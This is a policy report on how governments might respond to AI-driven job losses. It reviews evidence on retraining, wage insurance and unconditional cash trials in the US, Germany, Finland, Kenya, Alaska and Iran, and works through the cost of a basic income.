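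Retraining takes time to improve people's job prospects. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, pooled more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes. Training raised participants' chance of being in work by about 2 percentage points in the first year after it ended and by 6 to 7 points later. These gains are useful, but for most participants the training did not change whether they found work.

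The American programme closest to the case of AI was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered training and extended benefits to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, found that in the fourth year participants earned about $3,300 less than similar unemployed people who had not taken part. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found instead that participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual gain had faded to nothing by the end. Hyman's estimate deserves more weight because some officials approved applications more readily than others, so luck largely decided which workers in his study got help. D'Amico and Schochet had to assume that they had matched people well. Even on Hyman's estimate, the gains from retraining did not last, and AI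 could shorten the useful life of new skills further.

Training works best when it leads directly to employers who are hiring. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of courses designed for particular industries and found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the following year. The programmes screened applicants and mostly served low-paid workers, so a laid-off analyst might gain less. According to Social Europe, about half of workers take part in continuing training, but the workers employers can most easily replace are the least likely to. The OECD has criticised German public training initiatives as "not sufficiently AI-focused".

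Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for an American adjustment programme for workers displaced by automation. Its budget would start at about $700 million a year, the level of the old trade programme, and grow if displacement increased. The starting budget would provide about $4,900 for each of the 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That might pay for a short course, but not for a year of support while someone changes occupation.

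Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The United States ran such a scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs because of trade and earned less than $50,000 in their new job. It made up half of the drop in pay for two years, up to a total of $10,000. A 55-year-old who went from $60,000 to $48,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed over the next two years, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The paper estimates that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

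This wage supplement is the most promising existing tool for the moderate case, in which displaced professionals can find work but at lower pay. However, the program was small, and the government stopped admitting new groups of workers in July 2022. The supplement would be less suited to a permanent, general fall in wages. Recipients would lose it after two years with no prospect of higher pay, and a government that extended it would have to spend more as wages fell further.

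### The people the systems miss

All these tools, apart from some kinds of training, are designed for people who start out with a job. Yet American employers seem to be adjusting to AI mainly by hiring fewer people in their early twenties, who often lack the work record that unemployment insurance requires. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, reports that Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, sees this as a reason to consider a basic income, which would also reach people who have been out of work for a long time.

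Means-tested benefits give unemployed young graduates limited support. A single British graduate under 25 can claim Universal Credit, but at £338.58 a month instead of the £424.90 paid to single people aged 25 and over. In Germany, officials generally assess a jobless graduate under 25 who lives with their parents as part of the parents' household, so a parent's salary can rule out any payment.

Self-employed people fare little better. American unemployment insurance normally excludes them. Congress created a temporary programme for them in March 2020, which suggests that a government can cover them quickly in an emergency, but let it end in September 2021. In Germany they can join the state insurance voluntarily, but only if they were previously insured and apply within three months of starting their business. In Britain, self-employed contributions do not count towards the six-month allowance.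 Freelancers can claim Universal Credit, but after the first year it generally treats them as earning at least a set minimum. A translator whose clients have switched to AI could therefore receive a smaller payment because of income they no longer earn.

Unemployment insurance usually pays nothing to people who keep their jobs on lower pay, because it covers the loss of a job or of hours. The fall in pay growth that Edlich and Slok estimate for exposed American occupations, worth about $4,800 a worker, would not qualify anyone for it. Universal Credit does top up low pay. If the British analyst moved to a job at £24,000 and paid £700 a month in rent, take-home pay would drop by £720 a month, and Universal Credit would make up about £170 of that, or nothing if the analyst had £20,000 in savings.

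A basic income would reach all these people without a new rule for each group. But it would be a poor substitute for the analyst's lost pay, so the gaps in coverage are a better argument for adding an unconditional payment to social insurance than for abolishing the insurance.

### Germany: new interest, stricter benefits

Nahles forecasts that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create about as many, which makes the losses less alarming. They also average only about 53,000 a year, while Germany's ageing workforce is shrinking by a net 500,000 people a year, according to Anadolu Ajansı's summary of a November 2026 interview. Nahles expects a shortage of skilled workers to be the country's biggest problem in five years.

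The forecast depends heavily on the new jobs appearing. If each displaced worker had the analyst's salary and spent a year on unemployment benefit before finding a new job, the cost would be about €2.5 billion a year. If the new jobs never appeared and none of the 800,000 worked again, the state would lose about €21.5 billion a year in tax and contributions by the end of the period, not counting benefits. Even if the jobs do appear, a 50-year-old bank analyst may not be able to fill a vacancy for an electrician. Nahles thinks skilled trades will hold up better than office work, and says graduates are already taking longer to find jobs, partly because of the weak economy.

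Wildberger has shown the most interest in basic income of anyone in the government. In March 2026 he said that an unconditional basic income could be part of the solution, but in an interview reported by osna.fm he added that people need purposeful activity and "can't simply stay at home watching videos endlessly without going mad". By October he had dropped the term as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept closely, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He spoke of raising money from growth and a tax on AI revenue to pay for retraining and rebuilding the labour market.

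Chancellor Friedrich Merz went less far. At the government's digital summit on 2 November, a journalist asked him whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* notes that the official answer of his party, the Christian Democrats, would have been "no". Merz replied that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that "many of these aspects" would need thought in the coming years. Supporters of basic income have taken this as an opening. Merz did not rule the idea out, but he did not commit to studying it, let alone introducing it.

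Logan, in *How is the German gov’t planning to regulate AI at work?*, reports that Germany's coalition government has chosen to concentrate on continuing education, and that the labour minister, Bärbel Bas, expects AI to restructure jobs more than eliminate them. By June 2026 the government had also abolished *Bürgergeld*, the basic benefit for people without work, according to World Socialist Web Site's *German government launches frontal assault on pensions* (2026), which fiercely opposes the change. The benefit that replaced it has stricter conditions, which moves policy further from an unconditional basic income. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that campaigns for basic income, wants the payment in place before a labour market crisis, according to Mureithi, but no one in the government has proposed this.

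### The United Kingdom: a minister's remark and a jobs guarantee

In January 2026 the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that the country would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land" industries that AI displaced. He suggested "some sort of UBI, some sort of lifelong learning mechanism as well". In the quoted remarks, Stockwood did not commit the government to a UBI, though Rogelberg presents them as a government weighing up the policy. Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs* describes the idea as discussed but not adopted. Stockwood was responsible for investment, while the Department for Work and Pensions runs the benefit system.

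On 8 September, an MP asked that department what it was doing about job losses from AI. Its answer, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), lists a new AI Economics Institute to study the effects and free AI training that aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. It also lists AI placements under the Jobs Guarantee scheme for young people, but does not mention basic income.

In November the UK government backed the main principles of a review of youth employment by Alan Milburn, a former health secretary. EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026) says the review covers about a million people aged 16 to 24 who are not in work, education or training. From April 2027, eligible Universal Credit claimants would get a Jobs Guarantee place sooner, and a policy paper with the full plans is due to follow that year. Milburn also proposes a means-tested Youth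 Allowance that would come with obligations.

In *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, written for BIEN, Lee (2026) objects that any means-tested payment shrinks as the recipient's circumstances improve, so it discourages the progress the review wants to reward. Milburn would soften this by letting young people earn some money before their allowance falls. That helps with a first part-time job, but the allowance still falls once they earn more. A basic income doesn't fall as earnings rise, although the taxes that fund it have a similar effect.

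On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had become a far more pressing issue during his four months in office. His office's statement that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), was about keeping humans in control of AI. Liz Kendall, who had been the cabinet minister responsible for AI, argued the same day that the effect on jobs was the more immediate concern. According to *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026), she noted that the Milburn review assumes a labour market with plenty of jobs. The review accepts that AI could change this but contains no alternative plan if it does.

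## What happened when people received unconditional cash?

In the most careful recent trials in rich countries, people who received unconditional cash worked about as much as, or slightly less than, comparable people who didn't receive it, and few stopped working. Their mental health improved for years in Germany but only briefly in the United States. In all these trials, a small number of people received payments for two or three years while employers were still hiring, and they paid no new tax to fund the payments.

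### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1980, the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax, the largest in Seattle and Denver. *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Robins, 1985) estimates that the programs led husbands to work the equivalent of about two fewer full-time weeks a year on average, and wives and single mothers about three fewer.

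Some of that fall may not have been real, because families who hid earnings from the researchers received larger payments. Many participants also dropped out, and the assignment to groups was not fully random. Early analyses suggested that the payments broke up marriages, which reduced political support for the idea, though later researchers disputed that finding.

*The Town with No Poverty* (Forget, 2011) found that during a cash experiment in the 1970s, hospital admissions among residents of Dauphin, Manitoba, fell by 8.5% relative to those of similar people elsewhere.

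### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, studied 1,000 people chosen by lottery to receive $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 who received $50. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40%. The charities that made the payments excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, who might have lost that support.

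*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, excluding the payments. Their employment rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, and they worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

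The size of the employment effect is uncertain. It was 2.2 points according to participants' own answers and 6.6 points according to employers' reports to the state, and the estimate of 3.9 combines the two. In both sources, most of the lost hours came from people not having a job rather than from workers reducing their hours.

Many supporters of basic income hope that people will use the security to find better jobs, retrain or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and could rule out a gain in pay of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but not measurably more likely to start one. Those in their twenties may have studied more, but the estimate is imprecise. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, which shows that they valued it more than the wages they gave up.

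Recipients spent more in every broad category, above all on everyday goods and services, and were not clearly wealthier after three years. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and mental health improved greatly in the first year, but these improvements had disappeared by the second. Blood tests showed no improvement in physical health.

### Twelve hundred euros a month in Germany

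The German trial began in June 2021 and also lasted three years. The campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen funded it with donations and paid recipients €1,200 a month, tax-free. More than two million people applied, and 122 received the payments, according to *The real effects of basic income* from the German Institute for Economic Research. The published analysis compares 107 of them with 1,580 similar people who received only small fees for answering surveys.

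The researchers chose people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. They excluded the long-term unemployed, whose benefits the state would have cut in response to the payment. Nearly everyone in the trial therefore had a job or was studying, and had sole control of the money.

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in employment between recipients and the comparison group in social security records, though some recipients moved from full-time to part-time work. In surveys, recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and slightly more of them were in training or education, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that lower tax and social insurance payments would add about 8 cents to the cost of each euro a government paid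 out.

Recipients' working hours rose by 1.4 a week over the trial, while the comparison group's rose by 2.8. Without the comparison group, it would have looked as if the payments made recipients work more.

The gains in wellbeing were large. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) combined answers about depression, stress, purpose and life satisfaction into one index. Recipients' scores rose by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, enough to move someone from the median to about the 65th percentile. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gain was still 0.36, although recipients were no longer clearly more satisfied with their income.

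Recipients' own reports suggest that they saved about a third of the money and gave away 7% to 8%. A third of the total is about €14,000, so many probably still had savings when the payments stopped, which may help explain why the gains lasted. Recipients also slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

All these wellbeing results are self-reported, and recipients knew they were taking part in a test of basic income. The researchers had planned to check stress by measuring the hormone cortisol in hair samples, but too few participants provided them. However, the improvement persisted for a year and a half after the payments stopped, which would be hard to explain by gratitude or politeness alone.

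The contrast with the United States is surprising, because the American participants were poorer and should have gained more from each dollar. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that American recipients had to support households of three on average with the money, so they had less freedom to change their own lives. They also point to Germany's health insurance and stronger safety net. Both explanations are plausible, but neither trial was designed to test them.

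### Replacing unemployment benefit in Finland

In January 2017 Finland's government replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with €560 a month for two years. Participation was compulsory. Another 173,222 claimants served as the comparison group. The payment roughly matched the benefit after tax, so recipients who stayed out of work were no richer. But they no longer had to look for work, and if they found a job they kept the whole €560.

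This made work pay much better. Under the ordinary rules, the average claimant who took a job at €2,000 a month would lose 65.5% of the wage to tax and withdrawn benefits and gain about €690 a month. In the trial, they would lose 42.5% and gain €1,150.

*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) found that in the first year, recipients were employed for only 1.5 days more than other claimants, who averaged 49 days. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to 6.6 days in the second year, but by then the government had tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit, which put more pressure on other claimants than on recipients. The study could not separate the effects of the two policies.

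Most of these people evidently faced bigger obstacles to work than poor incentives. About a third had only a basic education, a quarter spoke a foreign language, and one in six had a medical condition recorded by the employment service. A larger reward for working does little for someone no employer wants to hire. In the first year, recipients spent only 11% fewer days in training and other employment programmes than the comparison group, even though the state no longer required them to look for work. This was partly because those programmes paid a supplement.

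*Health effects of cash transfers* (Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho, 2025) used prescription and hospital records, which avoids relying on people's own reports of their health. Use of psychiatric drugs fell by 8% to 11%, with no detectable effect on other aspects of health. The paper attributes the fall mainly to money. Recipients' average income rose by 9% to 11%, because those who found work kept the payment and because the first payments overlapped with benefits the state still owed. Most recipients still claimed some unemployment benefit and had to follow its rules, so freedom from those rules probably mattered less.

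In *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues followed the participants to 2020 and found that their lives largely converged with the comparison group's after the payments ended. Unlike the Germans, most of the Finnish participants had received no extra money to save.

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

GiveDirectly, an American charity, is running the longest trial. In 2018 it began paying every adult in 44 villages in rural Kenya about $22.50 a month and promised to continue for twelve years. Adults in 80 other villages received the same monthly sum for two years, and those in another 71 received about $500 at once. Another 100 villages received nothing. Because it pays every adult in a village, this trial comes closer to a universal payment than trials in rich countries do.

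*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the villages after about two years. People in the villages with cash did not work less in total, but they moved from working for others to working for themselves. Villages promised twelve years of payments gained more businesses and revenue than those promised two, presumably because of the longer promise, since both had received nearly the same amount by then. Many people in the long-term villages turned their monthly income into capital by pooling it in savings clubs, whose members take turns collecting the whole pot.

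The money also reduced the share of people who had recently gone hungry by 5 to 11 percentage points, according to a survey during the pandemic. In the villages without payments, the share was 68%.

### Why the effects on work differ

The table sets out the effects in similar units. For the 1970s experiments, it converts the annual reductions into hours per week.

| Trial | Extra money for someone whose work did not change | Share of people in work | Working time |
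|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1968–1980 | Varied with earnings | Fell, by differing amounts | Husbands about 1.5 hours a week less; wives and single mothers about 2.3 less |
| United States, 2020–2023 | $950 a month above the comparison group | 3.9 points lower | 1.4 hours a week less (about 5%) |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | €1,200 a month | No clear change | 1.3 hours a week less (about 3%), possibly chance |
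| Finland, 2017 | None for those out of work | No clear change | 1.5 days a year more, possibly chance |
| Kenya, first two years | $22.50 a month | No overall fall in work | No overall fall in hours |

The American and German results are closer than they look. The German trial had only 107 recipients, so the researchers can't rule out a fall in employment of up to about 5 percentage points, which would be larger than the American fall. Their records imply that gross pay was about €120 a month lower than it would have been without the payments, or €10 lower for every €100 paid. The corresponding American figure is $16 per $100 for individuals and $29 for whole households. The German trial could not have detected the larger household effect because its participants lived alone at the start.

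Some of the remaining difference is probably due to who took part. Most of the Germans had steady jobs, whereas only 58% of the Americans were working when the trial began. People in insecure, badly paid work have less to lose by leaving it. But in the American trial, people above the poverty line seem to have cut their earnings more than those below it, and people without children more than parents, perhaps because the poorest households and those with children needed the wages.

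Recipients in Kenya were far poorer than those in the United States, and a little capital could raise their earnings. Someone who buys stock for a market stall, for example, has a reason to work more. An American who receives $1,000 a month usually can't turn it into a better job as directly.

Whether the cash replaces other benefits also matters. The American and German payments added to what people already had, so recipients could afford more time off. Finland's payment replaced a benefit, so people who stayed out of work gained almost no extra income, while those who found work were strongly rewarded. The Finnish experiment therefore tested whether better incentives increase employment, and it provides little evidence about how people respond to being richer.

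Larger and longer payments seem to have larger effects. Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid residents $400 a month for nine months, and researchers found no significant change in employment. In Compton, California, households received about $450 a month for two years, and their other income fell moderately.

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, the average effect was an increase of 0.8 percentage points. This doesn't overturn the finding from Texas and Illinois, because many of the pilots were small, and an estimate from a pilot with 100 recipients can easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

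*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. But its evidence includes participants' own accounts and pilots without random assignment. Many people found work as the pandemic receded, with or without a payment, so a rise in employment among recipients is weak evidence that cash helped unless a comparison group did worse. The larger trials instead support the conclusion that payments of this size cause a small reduction in work among people who are not desperately poor.

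### Alaska and Iran

Two governments have paid nearly everyone, for much longer than most trials have lasted. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into a Permanent Fund. Governor Jay Hammond wanted the fund to pay citizens a dividend, partly because he expected recipients to stop politicians from spending the fund. The first plan paid longer-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 the state instead paid $1,000 to each resident, including children.

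Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before Alaska introduced its dividend. They found no effect on overall employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. They suggest that some people worked less because they had more money, while the extra spending in shops and restaurants created jobs for others. A trial with a few hundred recipients scattered across a city would miss this job creation. The dividend is too small to live on, so the result can't show how people would respond to a full basic income.

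Hammond's political defence has protected the fund but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on the annual budget like any other spending. Since 2018 the legislature has also drawn on the fund to pay for public services, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as the first one, but worth less than a third as much after inflation.

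Iran's scheme was much larger relative to incomes. In December 2010 the government cut its fuel and bread subsidies, which quadrupled the price of rationed petrol, and compensated almost the whole population with 455,000 rials (then about $45) per person each month. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) followed households before and after the change and found no overall reduction in work, and some increase among women and self-employed men.

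That is the best evidence that a large national payment need not cause many people to stop working. But Iranians were also paying far more for energy, which offset part of the transfer, and many may have worked to keep up with prices. The government then left the payment at 455,000 rials for years while inflation destroyed most of its value. A basic income therefore needs a rule for raising it with prices or output.

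### Beyond the reach of a trial

People who know that a payment will stop have good reason to keep working or stay employable. The German payments totalled €43,200, while the same monthly sum over fifty years would total €720,000. Few people would give up a career for the first amount, but the second might persuade some to retire early or never take a job they dislike. A temporary payment could also exaggerate the effect, if people use the three years to take time off that they would otherwise have spread over a lifetime. The fall in the American recipients' earnings grew during the trial but narrowed towards its end, and more of them looked for jobs in the final year, which suggests that they were planning for the last payment.

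Studies of lottery winners provide some evidence about permanent gains, but their results vary as much as those of the trials. Vivalt and colleagues place their estimate above the effects found in Sweden and below those in a more recent American study. Lottery studies also can't show what would happen if everyone had a secure income. Attitudes to being out of work might change, and people might find it easier to take time off when their friends could do the same.

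Trials of isolated individuals can't show what would happen to prices and wages either. One tenant with an extra €1,200 has no effect on rents in Berlin, but landlords might charge more if every tenant had it. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-off grants in Kenya that amounted to about 15% of the local economy and found that prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Local businesses could sell more without much extra cost because they had spare capacity, which housing in a crowded city lacks.

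Bernhard and colleagues show in a model of job search that a basic income could raise or lower wages. Workers who can afford to wait may hold out for better pay. Others may accept lower pay for a pleasant job because the basic income makes up the difference, so employers capture part of the payment. A trial with 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million is too small to affect the labor market enough to show which effect would be larger.

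Donors funded the American and German trials, so every recipient gained the full amount. Under a national scheme, many people would pay more in new tax than they received. The average earner in the earlier example would end up $2,400 worse off and lose 30 cents of each additional dollar earned. The trials measure how people respond to having more money, but not how they respond to that tax. Finland also left income tax unchanged, so its recipients had a better incentive to work than they would under a self-financing scheme. Economists must use models to estimate the combined effect of the payment and the tax.

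### When jobs are scarce

The trials also took place when jobs were plentiful. Recipients who quit could reasonably expect to find another job, which may have affected how many quit. Work fell more in Texas, where employment was growing faster, than in Illinois. This is only weak evidence, because the two states differ in other ways, including the cost of living and the generosity of benefits. If the availability of jobs did make a difference, recipients would be less likely to quit once AI had made new jobs hard to find.

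A given fall in work would also have different consequences. Among 1,000 recipients, a drop of 3.9 percentage points means 39 fewer people have jobs. If they are nurses in a region with a shortage, the hospital can't replace them, so patients wait longer and the state loses the tax on 39 salaries.

Now suppose they are insurance analysts and that AI has left hundreds of other analysts unemployed. The company can fill all 39 posts, so output stays the same. The state collects as much tax as before and saves about €19,300 a year in benefits for each unemployed analyst hired, on the German figures given earlier. The basic income still has to be paid for, but the reduction in recipients' work costs almost nothing and spreads the remaining jobs more widely. A trial would record the loss of 39 jobs in both cases, because the replacements would be outside the sample.

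A country could face both situations at once, as Germany may, and a universal payment would make it easier for people in both kinds of job to work less. The fall in hours could do harm, depending on which jobs people left and whether unemployed people could do them. Under full automation, machines could do any work people gave up, so shorter hours would have little effect on output.

Bohmann and colleagues think that keeping their jobs helped the German recipients' mental health, since work provides company, status and a structure to the day as well as pay. Their results may therefore not apply to people who have lost their work for good. The Finnish trial is closer to that case because most of its recipients stayed out of work, and their use of psychiatric drugs still fell. But they lived in a country where most adults had jobs, so the trial can't show how a whole society would fare without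 enough jobs for everyone.

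## What would a basic income cost, and who would gain or lose?

A basic income large enough to live on would require large new taxes, but most of the money would go back to the people who paid them. Low earners would generally gain if the payment were added to their existing benefits, but many would lose if it replaced them.

### Gross and net cost

Suppose market income, which people receive from work and assets before taxes and benefits, averages $50,000 a person per year. The government pays everyone $12,000 a year and funds this by raising a flat tax on that income. The tax rate has to rise by 12,000 ÷ 50,000, or 24 percentage points, on top of the taxes that already pay for schools, hospitals and pensions.

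| Market income | Basic income | New tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,800 | +$7,200 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

The gross cost of a basic income is the sum of all the payments. The net cost is the total lost by people who pay more in new tax than they receive. Suppose ten people each receive $12,000, funded by a flat 24% income tax. Five have incomes of $20,000, two have $50,000 and three have $100,000. The gross cost is $120,000, or 24% of their combined income. The two people with $50,000, the average income, break even. The three richest lose $36,000 in total and the five poorest gain the same amount, so the net cost is 7.2% of combined income.

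The tax determines how far the scheme reduces inequality. As Growiec and colleagues point out, an equal payment does not change the absolute gaps between incomes. The person on $100,000 is $80,000 ahead of the person on $20,000 both before and after the payment. The 24% tax then cuts the gap to $60,800.

The net cost also depends on how quickly the government taxes the payment back. If it charged 50% on the first $24,000 of income instead, everyone with at least that much income would repay the whole $12,000. The five people on $20,000 would each gain only $2,000, and the net cost would fall to $10,000, or 2% of income, which the government would still have to raise from the better-off. A low net cost can therefore mean that low earners keep little of the payment and lose half of each extra dollar they earn.

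Under the flat tax, someone who breaks even still keeps 24 cents less of each additional dollar. If people responded by earning 10% less, average income would fall to $45,000 and the extra tax would have to rise to 26.7%.

### If only wages pay for it

Labour bears most of the tax burden in Western democracies because it is harder to move abroad than capital, according to Jean (2026), in *Universal Basic Income*. If the government put the whole cost of the payment on wages, the extra tax rate would be

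(payment ÷ average income) ÷ labour share.

With a labour share of 60%, wages average $30,000 a person and the extra tax rate on wages is 40%. If AI reduces the labour share to 40%, wages average $20,000 and the extra rate rises to 60%. At a labour share of 24%, the new tax would take all wages. These figures assume that nobody works less or hides earnings, which is implausible at such rates. A worker who already pays 30% tax would keep 10 cents of each extra dollar if the new rate were 60%.

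The tax would also take money from the wrong people. Someone earning $50,000 in wages would lose $8,000 at the 40% rate and $18,000 at the 60% rate, while someone with $100,000 in dividends and no job would gain $12,000.

Growth could ease the problem. If average income rose to $75,000 while the labour share fell to 40%, wages would still average $30,000, so the tax rate on wages would stay at 40%. But the payment would be worth only 16% of average income, down from 24%. A tax on all income would not depend on the labour share if the government could collect it from owners of capital.

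### American and British budgets

Paying $10,000 a year to each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost $3.4 trillion gross. Quartz estimates $3 trillion. *Debatable*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, puts the cost of $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion, or half the federal budget. Both estimates imply only about 300 million recipients. Paying $12,000 a year to the whole population would cost $4.1 trillion.

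Borrowing could not cover such sums for long. In September 2026 President Trump promised every adult citizen a single payment of $5,000 if his party kept control of Congress. CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, estimates in *$5,000 Dividends Would Cost $1.2 Trillion* that making the payment in 2027 without new taxes would raise that year's deficit to 9.4% of GDP and probably increase inflation and interest rates. The national debt had already passed $40 trillion in August (Fortune, 2026). A universal $10,000 payment would cost nearly three times as much as Trump's, and the government would owe it every year.

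British estimates differ even more, mainly because some are gross and others net. In *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, Nicholson estimates that paying every adult about £400 a month would cost more than £200 billion a year, comparable to the National Health Service budget. In *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, Widerquist and Arndt (2023) estimate that a larger payment of £8,040 a year for adults and £4,020 for children would cost £45 billion, or about 2% of GDP.

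Nicholson gives the gross cost, whereas Widerquist and Arndt give the net cost and assume a 50% tax rate for people who gain from the scheme. If that tax started with the first pound earned, someone living alone would repay the whole £8,040 once they earned about £16,000. The scheme looks affordable on these terms, but a full-time worker would gain much less than the size of the payment suggests.

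### Who loses when benefits go

Widerquist and Arndt designed their scheme so that nobody in the poorest fifth would lose money when existing benefits were removed. A less careful replacement of benefits could increase poverty. Browne and Immervoll (2018), in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*, tested such a replacement for Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom with a computer model that applies each country's tax and benefit rules to household survey data.

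In their simulation, everyone below retirement age receives the payment. It replaces most benefits for people of working age and their children, including unemployment insurance, family benefits and early retirement pensions. The government taxes the payment and abolishes tax-free allowances, the income people can earn before paying tax. Browne and Immervoll then set the payment at the level that leaves the budget unchanged. The table shows their results under 2015 rules, with poverty estimates from OECD (2017).

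| Country | Monthly payment per adult, after tax | Monthly poverty line for a single person | Increase in tax revenue, share of GDP | People who fall into poverty | People who escape poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 10.2% | 3% | 2% |
| France | €456 | €909 | 5.6% | 5% | 2% |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | £702 | 6.1% | 7% | 2% |

The basic income is at most about half of the poverty line, despite large tax increases. In the United Kingdom, the poverty rate in working-age households rises from 10% to 15%. For the basic income to match the country's existing minimum-income benefit, the government would have to raise all income tax rates by a quarter, for example from 20% to 25%. These increases and the loss of allowances would nearly double its revenue from income tax and social contributions.

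The biggest losers are people whose present benefits exceed the basic income, such as early retirees and many unemployed workers in France and Italy. People aged 55 to 64 are the most likely to lose. The German insurance analyst described earlier would lose more than €1,000 a month, just after losing a salary, if Germany replaced the analyst's unemployment benefit of about €1,600 a month with its basic rate of €563.

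Many middle-income households gain from a basic income because they receive no means-tested benefits now. In the United Kingdom, gains are more common in the poorest group than among people who are slightly better off, partly because many poor families do not claim the benefits they are entitled to.

Finland's benefits agency replied that the outcome depends on the model of basic income and on what happens to other benefits (Kela's *The OECD and the problems of basic income*). *Not that basic* supports this objection, arguing that a low, partial payment may make more sense than a full one that replaces most of the existing system. The simulation is good evidence against abolishing most benefits to fund a flat payment. It provides much less evidence about a payment that governments add to those benefits, although keeping the benefits would save less money and so require more tax revenue.

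### Disability, housing and children

Disabled people often face extra costs for care, equipment or transport, which a payment for ordinary living expenses does not cover. Browne and Immervoll therefore let claimants keep any disability benefit above the basic income. This protects them, but officials still have to assess who is disabled and how much help each person needs. According to Quartz, Acemoglu has called replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea", partly because people with severe health conditions could lose adequate care.

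Housing costs vary too much for a flat payment to cover them efficiently. If a British tenant pays £700 a month in rent, raising the basic income by £700 would cover it, but the government would have to pay every other adult the same increase, at a gross cost of more than £450 billion a year. Keeping a separate housing benefit for those who need it would cost far less. Browne and Immervoll keep one, but they count the basic income when calculating how much help with rent a household can receive. A tenant could therefore gain less from the basic income than a homeowner with the same earnings, because the tenant could lose some housing benefit.

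The government has to choose a rate for children. The British version in the simulation pays £189 a month per child, so a lone parent with one child receives £419 while a couple without children receives £460. Existing benefits usually give couples less than twice the single rate, because couples share housing and bills, and often give lone parents extra. So in the simulation, low-income lone parents lose and many childless couples gain. A higher rate for children or a separate supplement for lone parents could prevent the lone parents' losses. The supplement would cost less, but officials would have to check who lived with whom.

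### Paying everyone or only those in need

A means-tested payment can leave everyone with the same net income as a universal one, as the negative income tax does, even though the usual case for targeting is that a government wastes money by paying people who don't need it. Among the ten people above, the government could pay $12,000 minus 24 cents for each dollar of income, and charge the 24% tax only on income above $50,000. It would pay out $36,000 instead of $120,000, but everyone's net income would stay the same.

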